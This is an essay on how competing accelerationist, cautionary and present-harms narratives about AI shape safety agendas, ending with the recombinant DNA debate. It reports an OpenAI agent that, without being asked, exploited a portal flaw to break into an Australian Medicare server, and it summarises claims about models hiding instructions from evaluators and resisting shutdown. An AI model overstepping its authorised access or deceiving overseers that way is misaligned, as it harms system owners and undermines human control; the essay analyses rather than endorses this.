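# How contests between accelerationist and cautionary narratives shape AI safety agendas

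## What is a framing contest, and how can it set an agenda?

A framing contest is a struggle between groups who each want decisions to be based on their own description of an issue. Several such contests now concern artificial intelligence (AI). People who tell an accelerationist narrative expect faster progress to bring great benefits or national strength, and they see delay as the main danger. Those who tell a cautionary narrative think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want limits, testing or a slower pace. Others tell a present-harms narrative, in which the most important risks are those already here, including bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. The three groups disagree about which of AI's risks deserve attention. The agenda is the set of risks that researchers study, funders pay to address and governments regulate at a given time.

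Long before AI became a political issue, scholars studied framing contests over recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They asked whether the description that prevailed also determined what experts went on to examine. *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) traces the underlying idea to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in 1922 that the world is too large for anyone to know directly, so people act on simplified pictures of it.

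### What a frame contains

*Framing*, by the communication scholar Entman (1993), gives the definition in general use. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Framing can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American reporters who used a "cold war" frame, for example, identified foreign civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not do all four, and one sentence can do several. A frame becomes a narrative when people tell it as a story about where a technology is heading and who will gain or lose.

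The best-known evidence that selection matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the subjects, 72 per cent chose the certain option. The researchers then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. With this wording, only 22 per cent chose the certain option. The expected number of survivors is 200 under every option, so the change of wording reversed the majority.

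What a frame omits can also shape the agenda. In Entman's account, American political elites argued before the 1991 Gulf War over whether to fight at once or give sanctions more time. They did not argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, few members of the public took it up, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

Real disputes are messier than the disease experiment, which gave people a single frame on a matter they had never thought about. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it swayed anyone, because readers filter what they read through ideas they already hold. According to the research Guber reviews, framing works best on technical and unfamiliar issues and poorly against settled values or party loyalties, and an appealing counterframe can cancel much of its effect. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani's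 study of nuclear power in the media developed the point about values. AI is technical enough for framing to work well, but it also has many counterframes.

### One breach, three frames

In June 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website. Researchers at the American company OpenAI had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found that commands entered through the public query page of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, would run on the server without a login. It used this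 flaw to get into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, where it read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Two weeks later, Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

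Few people dispute this sequence. The table sorts what a typical speaker from each camp would make of it into Entman's four functions.

| Function | Accelerationist speaker | Cautionary speaker | Present-harms speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A weak statistics portal, and the danger that officials overreact | An AI system that worked its way around repeated refusals | A company's product that broke into a public service |
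| Cause | A software flaw and a research model without the usual safeguards | Goal-seeking systems that nobody can reliably control | A firm that does not pay for the damage its software does |
| Moral judgement | A regrettable error, small beside the benefits of AI | Recklessness about a danger that grows with capability | Negligence, with "rogue agents" as the excuse |
| Remedy | Patch the portal, tighten internal controls, report faster, carry on | Test and contain agents before building more capable ones | Make the firm liable, and prosecute if the law allows |

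Accelerationists could use some of what Australian ministers said about the OpenAI breach, although the ministers were not accelerationists. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and pointed out that the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. He also condemned OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament and set out new internal measures. Accelerationists prefer this kind of remedy. In their view, a firm that finds and repairs its own mistake needs little more from the state, and heavy regulation harms the patients and workers who wait longer for what AI could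 give them.

To a cautionary speaker, it doesn't matter that the data was dull, because the same behaviour would carry over to a hospital or a power grid. *Hostile acts without intent*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, comes close to this frame. It describes a frontier model that hacked a government "of its own volition" and asks who is in control of such systems. A cautionary speaker would say part of the answer is that OpenAI needed almost two months to record what its own model had done.

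In *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) rejected the idea of a wayward machine and argued that either the person who typed the prompt or the corporation that produced the code had made a mistake. If nobody can tell which, he argued, each should be liable for the full loss. He added that corporations are more comfortable talking about "rogue agents" than about their own responsibility. Yet like the cautionary camp, he thinks that nobody can inspect a large model and work out why it acted as it did, and that external guardrails will fail because the program will treat them as obstacles. He differs from that camp over whom to blame, which leads him to propose liability as the remedy.

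Small choices of wording can also help frame an issue. Marles spoke of "aggregated medical statistics", but the summary at the top of Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, in *Scientific American*, refers to "health care records", which readers could easily picture as patient files.

### How a contest runs

A framing contest requires people to press their competing frames on others with whom they must make a decision. The management scholar Sarah Kaplan observed this during months inside a manufacturer of communications technology, which she calls CommCorp, after the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s had collapsed. Managers had to choose which research projects to keep funding while nobody knew which markets would recover. Kaplan (2008) reported in *Framing Contests* that each manager had a frame about where the market was going and what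 kind of solution would suit it. The managers could reach a decision without much trouble when their frames already agreed, but they turned to politics when their frames clashed.

The managers framed projects mainly in two ways. They tried to build legitimacy for their frames and for themselves by producing market data, citing customers, claiming to be the ones who understood the technology, or casting doubt on a rival's figures and standing. They also tried to realign frames, either by recasting a project so that it addressed a colleague's concerns as well as their own or by linking two frames that had seemed incompatible. If enough people accepted a frame, it prevailed and the firm acted on it. Otherwise the contest ended in deadlock, managers put off the decision, and the project drifted.

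Both moves appear in the Medicare affair. Dana McKay, a computing scholar at RMIT University, attacked the legitimacy of the term "misaligned". In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), she said that applying it to the agent was "a bit disingenuous" because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles. Australian Prime Minister Albanese attempted a realignment. He spoke of AI's "enormous economic opportunity" and then of the need for guardrails to keep humans in control, which presents regulation as a way to secure the benefits rather than limit them.

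Kaplan concluded that the managers who were most skilled at framing shaped the frame that prevailed, and that framing is part of how people reach decisions as well as how they justify them later. A strength of her study is that she observed the arguments before anyone knew who would win. But she studied only one firm, where the managers shared an employer and had senior executives who could settle the matter, unlike the participants in a national dispute about AI.

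National disputes also take place against a background of longer-lasting visions, which Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, calls sociotechnical imaginaries. These are shared visions of a desirable future, reached through technology, that institutions back and keep in public view. She and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in two countries. American officials presented the state as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented the state as building a strong, modern nation. An imaginary is broader than a frame, which concerns a particular issue, and ministries, budgets and laws support it. People whose frame fits the prevailing imaginary have less persuading to do.

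### Four routes from frame to agenda

Winning a framing contest does not by itself change what people study or regulate, but it can lead to such changes by at least four routes, often several at once.

A framing contest sets an agenda most directly by defining what counts as a risk. Guber borrows the political scientist Deborah Stone's point that a bad condition becomes a public problem only when people see it as "caused by human actions and amenable to human intervention". Rachel Carson had to show that pesticides were killing wildlife before anyone could propose to control them. Once people accept a definition, it affects what work they want done. Those who see the Medicare breach as a server flaw will want security engineers to patch it. Those who see a loss of control will want research on how agents behave under pressure, and those who see negligence will want a better liability law.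 OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to a mailbox for tips from the public. Services Australia's cybersecurity staff then spent days checking whether the vulnerability was real. According to Information Age, nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of it. The choice of mailbox probably explains more of the delay than the wording does, but the wording did suggest a problem for technicians.

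Advocates can also move an issue to another venue, or body with authority over it. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made this central to their account of policy change. In their account, a group that keeps losing before one body redescribes the issue so that it falls under a friendlier one. Each venue has its own rules about what matters. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI. A lawyer who spoke to Information Age explained that a criminal case would be difficult because an AI agent has no legal personality and cannot hold intent. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the company or a person in it, about acts they may not have foreseen. Parliament would not need to prove this to write a new law, so a complaint against the company that failed in court could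 still succeed there.

The choice of venue tends to determine who counts as an expert, although people also fight over that separately. Albanese's taskforce included his own department, the National Cybersecurity Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence and cybersecurity agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. His list named no consumer or competition regulator. Such a group knows how to reconstruct an intrusion and test a model. It has less reason to ask whether the firm's market position lets it pass the costs of its errors to others, and questions that no member can answer seldom get into the report. The government may not have chosen this frame deliberately, since it plainly needed people who could examine a server.

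Lock-in works more slowly. *Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, then offered a national path through the disruption and committed large sums to it. The paper argues that this money helps to bring about the future that the strategies announced. In rough outline, leaders make a promise and investment follows. The investment pays for staff, buildings and contracts, and the people who hold them then need the promise to come true, as do the officials who announced it. Risks that the programme can manage get funding, but a risk that would stop it becomes hard to admit. Cautionary programmes can become locked in the same way. An institute that a government founds to test for catastrophic risks will hire people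 who know how to do that, and they will look for their next questions in the same field. Strategy documents show that promises and budgets went together, but they cannot show by themselves that the promises caused the spending. A government might have invested for the expected returns and written the promise afterwards to justify the spending.

### Interests, events and three tests

In all four routes, frames may change nothing, because people with money and power may get the agenda they want and choose words to suit it. This explanation is clearly plausible for AI, where companies have a lot to lose from liability and delay. Kaplan's study partly answers this objection, because the managers' frames shaped what they saw as their interests before there was any decision to justify. But those managers faced an uncertain market, and in a more certain one their interests might have been clear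 from the start.

Another rival explanation is that agendas are set by focusing events, which are sudden, visible events, such as accidents, that draw attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the concept, had in mind disasters that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. The Medicare breach fits that description poorly. It did no visible harm, and it had no political effect for three months because hardly anyone knew of it. Once Albanese disclosed it, it dominated a press conference on the other side of the world. Events of this kind seem to need someone to publicise and interpret them, so framing can matter even when an event is what first draws attention to the problem.

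Three tests help to tell the explanations apart, though none is decisive. The simplest is timing. If a frame shaped an agenda, it must have spread before the agenda changed, and preferably before any money or accident that might also explain the change. When Albanese announced the breach, parliament had already set up a committee on AI and the government was already preparing standards legislation, so the breach cannot have put AI law on the Australian agenda. Information Age makes the more modest judgement that it gave the government "more fuel" for a law planned for 2027. Timing is better at ruling out an explanation than at confirming one, because an earlier frame may have been a response to an earlier event. OpenAI's agents, for example, had already attacked several other platforms in July.

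Topics that dropped off the agenda can also help show whether interests or framing shaped it. If interests set the agenda, we would expect powerful groups to bury topics that would cost them money. If framing set it, we would expect topics that don't fit the prevailing frame to disappear even when they threaten nobody's income and the evidence for them is as good as before. To use this test, an observer has to show that someone raised the missing topic at the time. The Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi, for example, called for a moratorium on new data centres until AI regulation was in place. But if that proposal drops off the agenda, interests will explain it at least as well as framing, because a moratorium would be very costly to the industry.

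The remaining test is to compare a similar case under another frame, which is the closest history comes to Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. Quiggin compares the OpenAI incident with network failures at the telephone companies Telstra and Optus, which left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number. People blamed the corporations rather than the computers, and he infers that talk of AI agents has shifted responsibility away from OpenAI. The contrast is suggestive, but the cases differ in more than the frame. The telephone companies were running their own networks, and the failures put lives at risk. OpenAI's model got into somebody else's server by a method nobody had asked for, and nobody is known to have been harmed. Ministers also blamed OpenAI, at least for being slow to report the incident.

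### Convergence and closure

People who have fought over a frame for years may move towards each other (convergence), or their opposed frames may persist despite new evidence, events or negotiation (entrenchment). They can converge in their beliefs, their vocabulary or the policies they accept. Observers who see one kind of convergence often assume the others.

Beliefs converge when opponents come to hold more similar views about the facts, such as how likely an agent is to escape control. Researchers can measure this with surveys and forecasts if they question the same people more than once. Shared vocabulary is easier to observe but is weaker evidence of convergence. Researchers who worried about advanced AI first used the term "misaligned", and OpenAI now uses it to describe its own agents' conduct. The company can use the word without accepting the remedy those researchers usually attach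 to it. McKay's objection suggests that the word may even help the company by turning a question about a firm into one about a machine.

Opponents can also agree on a policy for incompatible reasons. Quiggin expects that making AI companies pay for the damage they cause would, in all probability, "drastically slow" the race to build more powerful agents, and he welcomes that as good for the environment and the economy. Many cautionary speakers would welcome the same slowdown because they fear a catastrophe. Allies with such different reasons can pass one law together and still split over the next.

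A controversy reaches closure when people stop actively disputing it, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. This can happen because a court rules, a company withdraws its product, one side runs out of money, or the public loses interest. Opponents can also agree on a policy without reaching closure, if they keep arguing about why it was needed. A deadlock like the one Kaplan saw isn't closure either, because managers who have put off a decision can reopen it at the next meeting. In Australia, the dispute over the breach was still open in December 2026, when documents had just gone before parliament and the legislation was yet to come. If a law passes in 2027 and the dispute dies down, that alone won't show whether Quiggin or OpenAI thinks differently about who was at fault.

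## Which narratives about AI compete, and who tells them?

Members of all three camps had set out their views well before the Medicare breach. Their arguments rest on different premises and kinds of evidence, and some arguments that people usually group together are independent of one another.

### The case for speed

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to a May 2022 Twitter post by an account called Beff Jezos. *Forbes* later revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted that July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from a theory that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more energy. In their view, life does this well, intelligence does it better, and a capitalist economy is a form of intelligence that moves resources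 to where they are most useful. They also borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which holds that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, and that regulators rely on simple models of a system too complex for anyone to steer. They conclude that society should let markets find uses for new technology and help speed up the process.

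The physics gives this argument little support, because a tendency in nature is no reason to help it along. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, imagining a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's death is the "will of the universe". The argument about variety is better and doesn't need thermodynamics, since people who try many things often learn faster than a central planner. But it depends on the rest of society surviving a failed experiment, and the cautionary camp denies that this holds for advanced AI. The founders of e/acc also say they have no special loyalty to biological life, so they can accept a future in which machines succeed humans.

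In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen defends accelerationism on grounds of human welfare, without asking anyone to welcome such successors. He argues that welfare depends on economic growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are shrinking across the developed world and resources are limited, he says, only technology can sustain growth for ever. He thinks markets are the best way to produce technology and that they spread the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since AI could help to cure diseases and prevent car crashes.

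Andreessen's evidence is mostly historical. He credits technology with ending hunger, darkness and pandemics. He blames the stunting of nuclear power on the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until someone shows it to be safe. He proposes no law in the manifesto, but he lists the ideas he wants to defeat, including "existential risk" and "tech ethics", so he treats the cautionary and present-harms camps as parts of one campaign.

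Will Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, put the point about delay in economic terms. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that precaution has value because it keeps options open. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added that people forgo returns while they wait. Rinehart would accept even large existential risks if advanced AI reduced mortality. In these terms, part of the dispute is about how many lives would be lost through a year's delay and how much that delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe. The history of vaccines and electric light helps in estimating the harm from delay, but it is much less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, because people survived the mistakes they made with those technologies and could correct them.

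The argument from a race with China rests on the premises that the leading country in AI will gain wealth and military power, that China is close behind, and that American rules slow only American firms. It doesn't depend on physics or on much faith in markets. The United States government's *AI Action Plan* adds that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). People who accept this argument want light regulation at home, but many also want subsidies, tariffs and limits on trade, which would normally conflict with Andreessen's free-market premises.

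People who want the United States to beat China also disagree about how to do it. Michel Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, points out that safety advocates want to deny China advanced chips, while their opponents want to sell chips widely so that other countries come to depend on American technology. Chris Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, rejects the race altogether and wants the United States and China to treat AI safety as a shared priority.

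Some technology enthusiasts think maximal accelerationism is self-defeating. Anton Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, calls it "more luxury belief than policy platform". He expects voters to stop progress unless its supporters admit that AI has risks and help manage them.

### The case for caution

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, makes the most pessimistic case. The argument in MIRI's *The Problem*, which it published in 2025, has five steps:

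1. AI will not stop improving at the human level. Computers tend to overtake people soon after they match them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to beating every human standard in three days.
2. A superintelligent system would pursue goals persistently, because long and complicated tasks require it. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, yet it changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them and never stops trying to win.
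3. Its goals would probably be the wrong ones. Developers reward a system for good behaviour and cannot check what it is really aiming at. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and they ended up with a taste for junk food.
4. Almost any wrong goal would give the system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, and it would be clever enough to succeed.
5. Governments can prevent this by making sure that nobody builds such a system until scientists agree on how to do it safely.

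MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent if governments do not act aggressively and soon. They first want an "off switch", which means tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced work to a few monitored sites and agreeing on who can order a shutdown. They then want a worldwide halt. They think it doesn't matter who builds a superintelligence first, because they expect it to kill its makers along with everyone else.

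The steps are not equally well supported. For the claim about goals, MIRI cites an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them hidden during evaluations and worked out, clumsily, when to lie. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its methods for controlling models would not work on a superintelligence. This evidence makes it plausible that bad goals could survive training, but it doesn't show that they almost always would, so the figure of 90 per cent rests heavily on MIRI's own judgement. MIRI also says that nobody can fully test a theory of how a superintelligence would behave with power without giving it power. If that is right, the evidence available beforehand will always be indirect, which makes the argument hard to refute or confirm.

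Two short public documents took the cautionary narrative to a wider audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, objected in *Time* that a pause was not enough. In May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be given the same priority worldwide as pandemics and nuclear war. As Justen notes, the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Entman's terms, the sentence defines a problem but names no cause and no specific remedy. A chief executive could therefore sign it and go on to train a larger model, which the pause letter would have ruled out.

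Many people in the cautionary camp think a catastrophe is possible rather than nearly certain, and they want neither a pause nor a halt. They argue that voluntary precautions will fall short because companies profit from speed while others bear much of the damage. According to *The AI factions*, Kate Gage's (2026) guide to American AI politics, this group wants binding rules for the most advanced developers. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Rinehart, defended a Californian bill of this kind by saying that safety standards would earn the industry the public trust it lacks and help society get the best from AI.

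This milder argument holds at a much lower probability of disaster than MIRI's, because even a small chance could justify tests that cost little, but it depends on the tests working. MIRI replies that a system waiting for its chance to seize power would pass them. Accelerationists object instead that large firms can afford the paperwork but their smaller rivals cannot.

### The case about present harms

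Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied bias in AI at Google until the company dismissed her, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines DAIR's research philosophy in detail. That philosophy starts from the idea that a technology's effects depend on who builds it and for whom. Funders and institutions now steer AI towards the interests of people who already have power. DAIR therefore wants the communities that live with a system to help choose the research questions, and it wants researchers to pay them for this work. It also considers deciding not to build something a respectable result.

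People in this camp can point to harms that researchers have already measured, such as racial bias in facial recognition and in software that informs prison sentences. People can take these harms seriously without accepting a forecast. But such findings don't rule out worse dangers later, and critics often say that this camp has too little to offer on that question.

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the other two camps together. They grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They say companies use talk of saving or benefiting humanity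 to escape responsibility for the people they harm. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems for defined tasks instead, since nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* similarly argues that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both treat AGI as imminent, which distracts people from hidden labour, biased algorithms and the rights of artists.

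There is good evidence for the common ancestry. Justen, who is far from hostile to AI safety, traces the movement to a 1990s mailing list called the Extropians. Yudkowsky wrote there, as did Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach superintelligence as fast as possible, and in 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. He now wants the whole field to stop. His change of mind suggests that a shared origin proves little, because people from the same small circle reached opposite conclusions about what to build. The history of an idea also can't settle whether it is true. Testing the separate charge of distraction would take evidence about research topics and budgets.

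### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text to represent each camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. They compared the future each text describes, the social order and values it favours, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much control it suggests people still have.

MIRI fears extinction, Andreessen expects abundance, and DAIR hopes for technology that is accountable to marginalised communities. MIRI would rely on international authorities, Andreessen on entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR on local people acting together. MIRI's text presents science as something that could escape human control, Andreessen's as the driver of material and moral progress, and DAIR's as a political activity like any other.

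Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each text presents AI's course as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends, whether that is a global halt, free markets or grassroots resistance. They call this determinism and think it narrows the choices that governments take seriously. They would prefer rules that officials adjust as they learn from experience.

"Determinism" seems too strong a word. The claim that AI will cause a disaster unless governments act is a conditional forecast of the kind most campaigners make, and a real determinist would have no reason to campaign. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that DAIR even insists people can reshape or refuse AI. Their comparison still supports the narrower point that all three texts describe a turning point with one acceptable way through it, and that readers who accept this picture will have little patience for partial measures.

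A single text also cannot show how much the members of a camp differ. MIRI is at the far end of the cautionary camp, and a document by people who want testing and binding rules would present a much less stark choice. Some of the contrast between the documents may also come from their genres, since Andreessen wrote a personal polemic and DAIR was explaining how it does research. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. They cite a broader one by the political scientist Onur Bakiner, who read 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law and found that different groups framed their concerns in distinct ways.

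They also see the narratives reflected in national policies, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which treated the computing power behind a model as a sign of danger. But they say they don't know how such ideas reach officials, and they suggest that future researchers interview the people involved. A policy may resemble a manifesto only because both drew on the same source, and interviews could help show whether that happened.

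### Why two sides are too few

In 2023 OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Prospect described the crisis as an apparent debate between two schools, the "doomers" and the accelerationists. That division leaves out the camp focused on AI's present harms and anyone who doubts that AI is exceptional.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, took the sceptical position in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades, while societies adapted. They argue that a technology has its main effects when organisations restructure their work around it, which happens slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Governments should therefore have time to respond to problems as they appear. Tech Policy Press associates this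 view with consumer protection, audits for bias in hiring software, and antitrust action against concentration in the industry, which are much the same policies that present-harms advocates want.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how quickly people put AI models to use, so fast progress in what the models can do doesn't refute it. AI agents pose a stronger challenge. OpenAI's model got into the Medicare portal without any Australian agency having to adopt it first. If agents can affect organisations that never chose to use them, slow adoption gives less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

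In the September 2026 edition of her guide, *The AI Factions*, Gage writes that left-wing AI populists are defined by their answer to "who has power?", and the other groups by their answer to "what is AI?". These populists think most people could accept the technology, but not its ownership by a small group of rich people. Many of them campaign to stop new data centres, partly to gain time for wider legislation. Right-wing populists also dislike concentrated power. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes their worries about American jobs, families and children, and their proposals to restrict data centres and minors' access to chatbots.

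Both populist groups would count as cautious on a simple scale from fast to slow, but the safety camp's remedy would not satisfy them, because a thoroughly tested model would still belong to the same few companies. The table lists five of the factions Gage identifies, with the narrative closest to each. She also identifies a sixth, the Pragmatists, who work on the wording of bills rather than on campaigns.

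| Faction | Main worry | What it wants | Closest narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Regulation that protects established firms and helps China | One federal law that overrides state laws | Accelerationist |
| AI Safety | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Binding rules for the leading developers | Cautionary |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination | Audits and protection from existing harms | Present-harms |
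| AI Populists | Control of AI by a wealthy few | Limits on data centres, and politicians who refuse the industry's money | Present-harms, in part |
| MAGA Populists (part of President Trump's base) | Big Tech's power, lost jobs, harm to children | Limits on data centres and on chatbots for minors | None closely |

These groups often use the same words for different things. In Gage's account, "safety" means preventing extinction to the AI Safety camp, preventing discrimination to the ethics camp and protecting children to MAGA supporters. The Tech Right sees it as a disguise for rules that large companies want in order to keep competitors out. A bill with "safety" in its title could therefore attract groups that agree on little else.

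### Companies that tell both stories

Several AI companies warn that their technology could be catastrophic and also say that America must stay ahead in building it. Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project (2026) in August, argued that the two narratives imply opposite policies. If AI might escape human control, countries should slow down and manage it together, but if AI is a race against an adversary, each country should go as fast as it can by itself. He singled out Anthropic, finding it hard to imagine "a more incoherent policy stance". The company supported a July letter that called for an international effort to pace AI development, yet it wants to keep advanced chips from China, whose cooperation any such effort would need.

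Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, in an essay that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*. He has also spent the year at odds with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, over China. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks told companies asking for a slowdown that they need no one's permission to slow down.

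Mueller prefers to see AI as one more part of a global digital economy that markets will keep in check. He calls this narrative less ideological than the others and says that it doesn't polarise people. But trusting markets to constrain AI also involves a judgment about which risks need attention, and claiming to be the only realist is a common tactic in framing contests. Kaplan's managers similarly claimed to be the ones who understood the technology.

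The best reply to his charge of incoherence is that a lead could give developers time for safety work. If American developers were nine months ahead and needed six months of safety work before taking a dangerous next step, they could stop, do the work and still get there first, which they could not do if they were level with their rivals. People at Anthropic and their supporters make a similar argument about a single firm. In Justen's summary, a cautious company at the frontier can do research on the most advanced models, set standards that embarrass its competitors into following, and warn governments when it sees trouble.

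This reply answers part of Mueller's objection. Export controls can lengthen a lead by slowing the country behind without speeding up the one in front, so a person can consistently want both chip controls and slower frontier AI development. It is also not absurd to negotiate with a rival while holding back its technology, since the United States did both with the Soviet Union.

But the reply works only if the safety problem can be solved before the lead runs out. Sacks estimates that America's lead is at most nine months, while MIRI thinks the research could take several generations. MIRI's governance team has considered an American national project to build superintelligence first and, according to a summary by 4o4-AI, concluded that only an off switch and a halt would avoid catastrophe.

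A national lead is also shared among competing companies. If two American firms are a month apart, neither can stop for six months without losing ground to the other, unless the government makes both of them stop. People who want to use the lead for safety work therefore need the kind of binding domestic regulation that most supporters of the race oppose.

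## What did the recombinant DNA debate leave out, and who brought it back?

Companies find it hard to stop when their rivals carry on, and biologists had the same difficulty in 1974. Several groups were preparing to use recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from different organisms and copying the result inside a bacterium, and a laboratory that paused might lose a discovery to one that didn't. Some Europeans suspected a trick. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss researcher who had heard that the Americans were running "a closed shop", exploring the technique themselves while urging everyone else to leave it alone. Yet laboratories everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

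The scientists who called for the pause won agreement partly by asking only how to do the experiments without letting anything dangerous escape. Other people had to ask elsewhere whether anyone should be redesigning living things and who would profit from it.

### From one experiment to a rulebook

The alarm began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from the virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall that Robert Pollack, who was teaching on the course, feared the result might give people cancer. Mertz dropped the experiment. Her concerns went beyond accidents, as Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins,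 and Its Commercial Fate*. A teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had taught her to ask who would control gene manipulation, and she later said she had largely shared the radical view that scientists should not develop genetic engineering at all.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting of "involved scientists". They acknowledged that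 their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

About 140 researchers met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead as long as the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. Work of minimal risk needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. For high-risk work, staff would pass through airlocks, change their clothes and shower on the way out. Researchers doing riskier work would also use weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with the most dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes.

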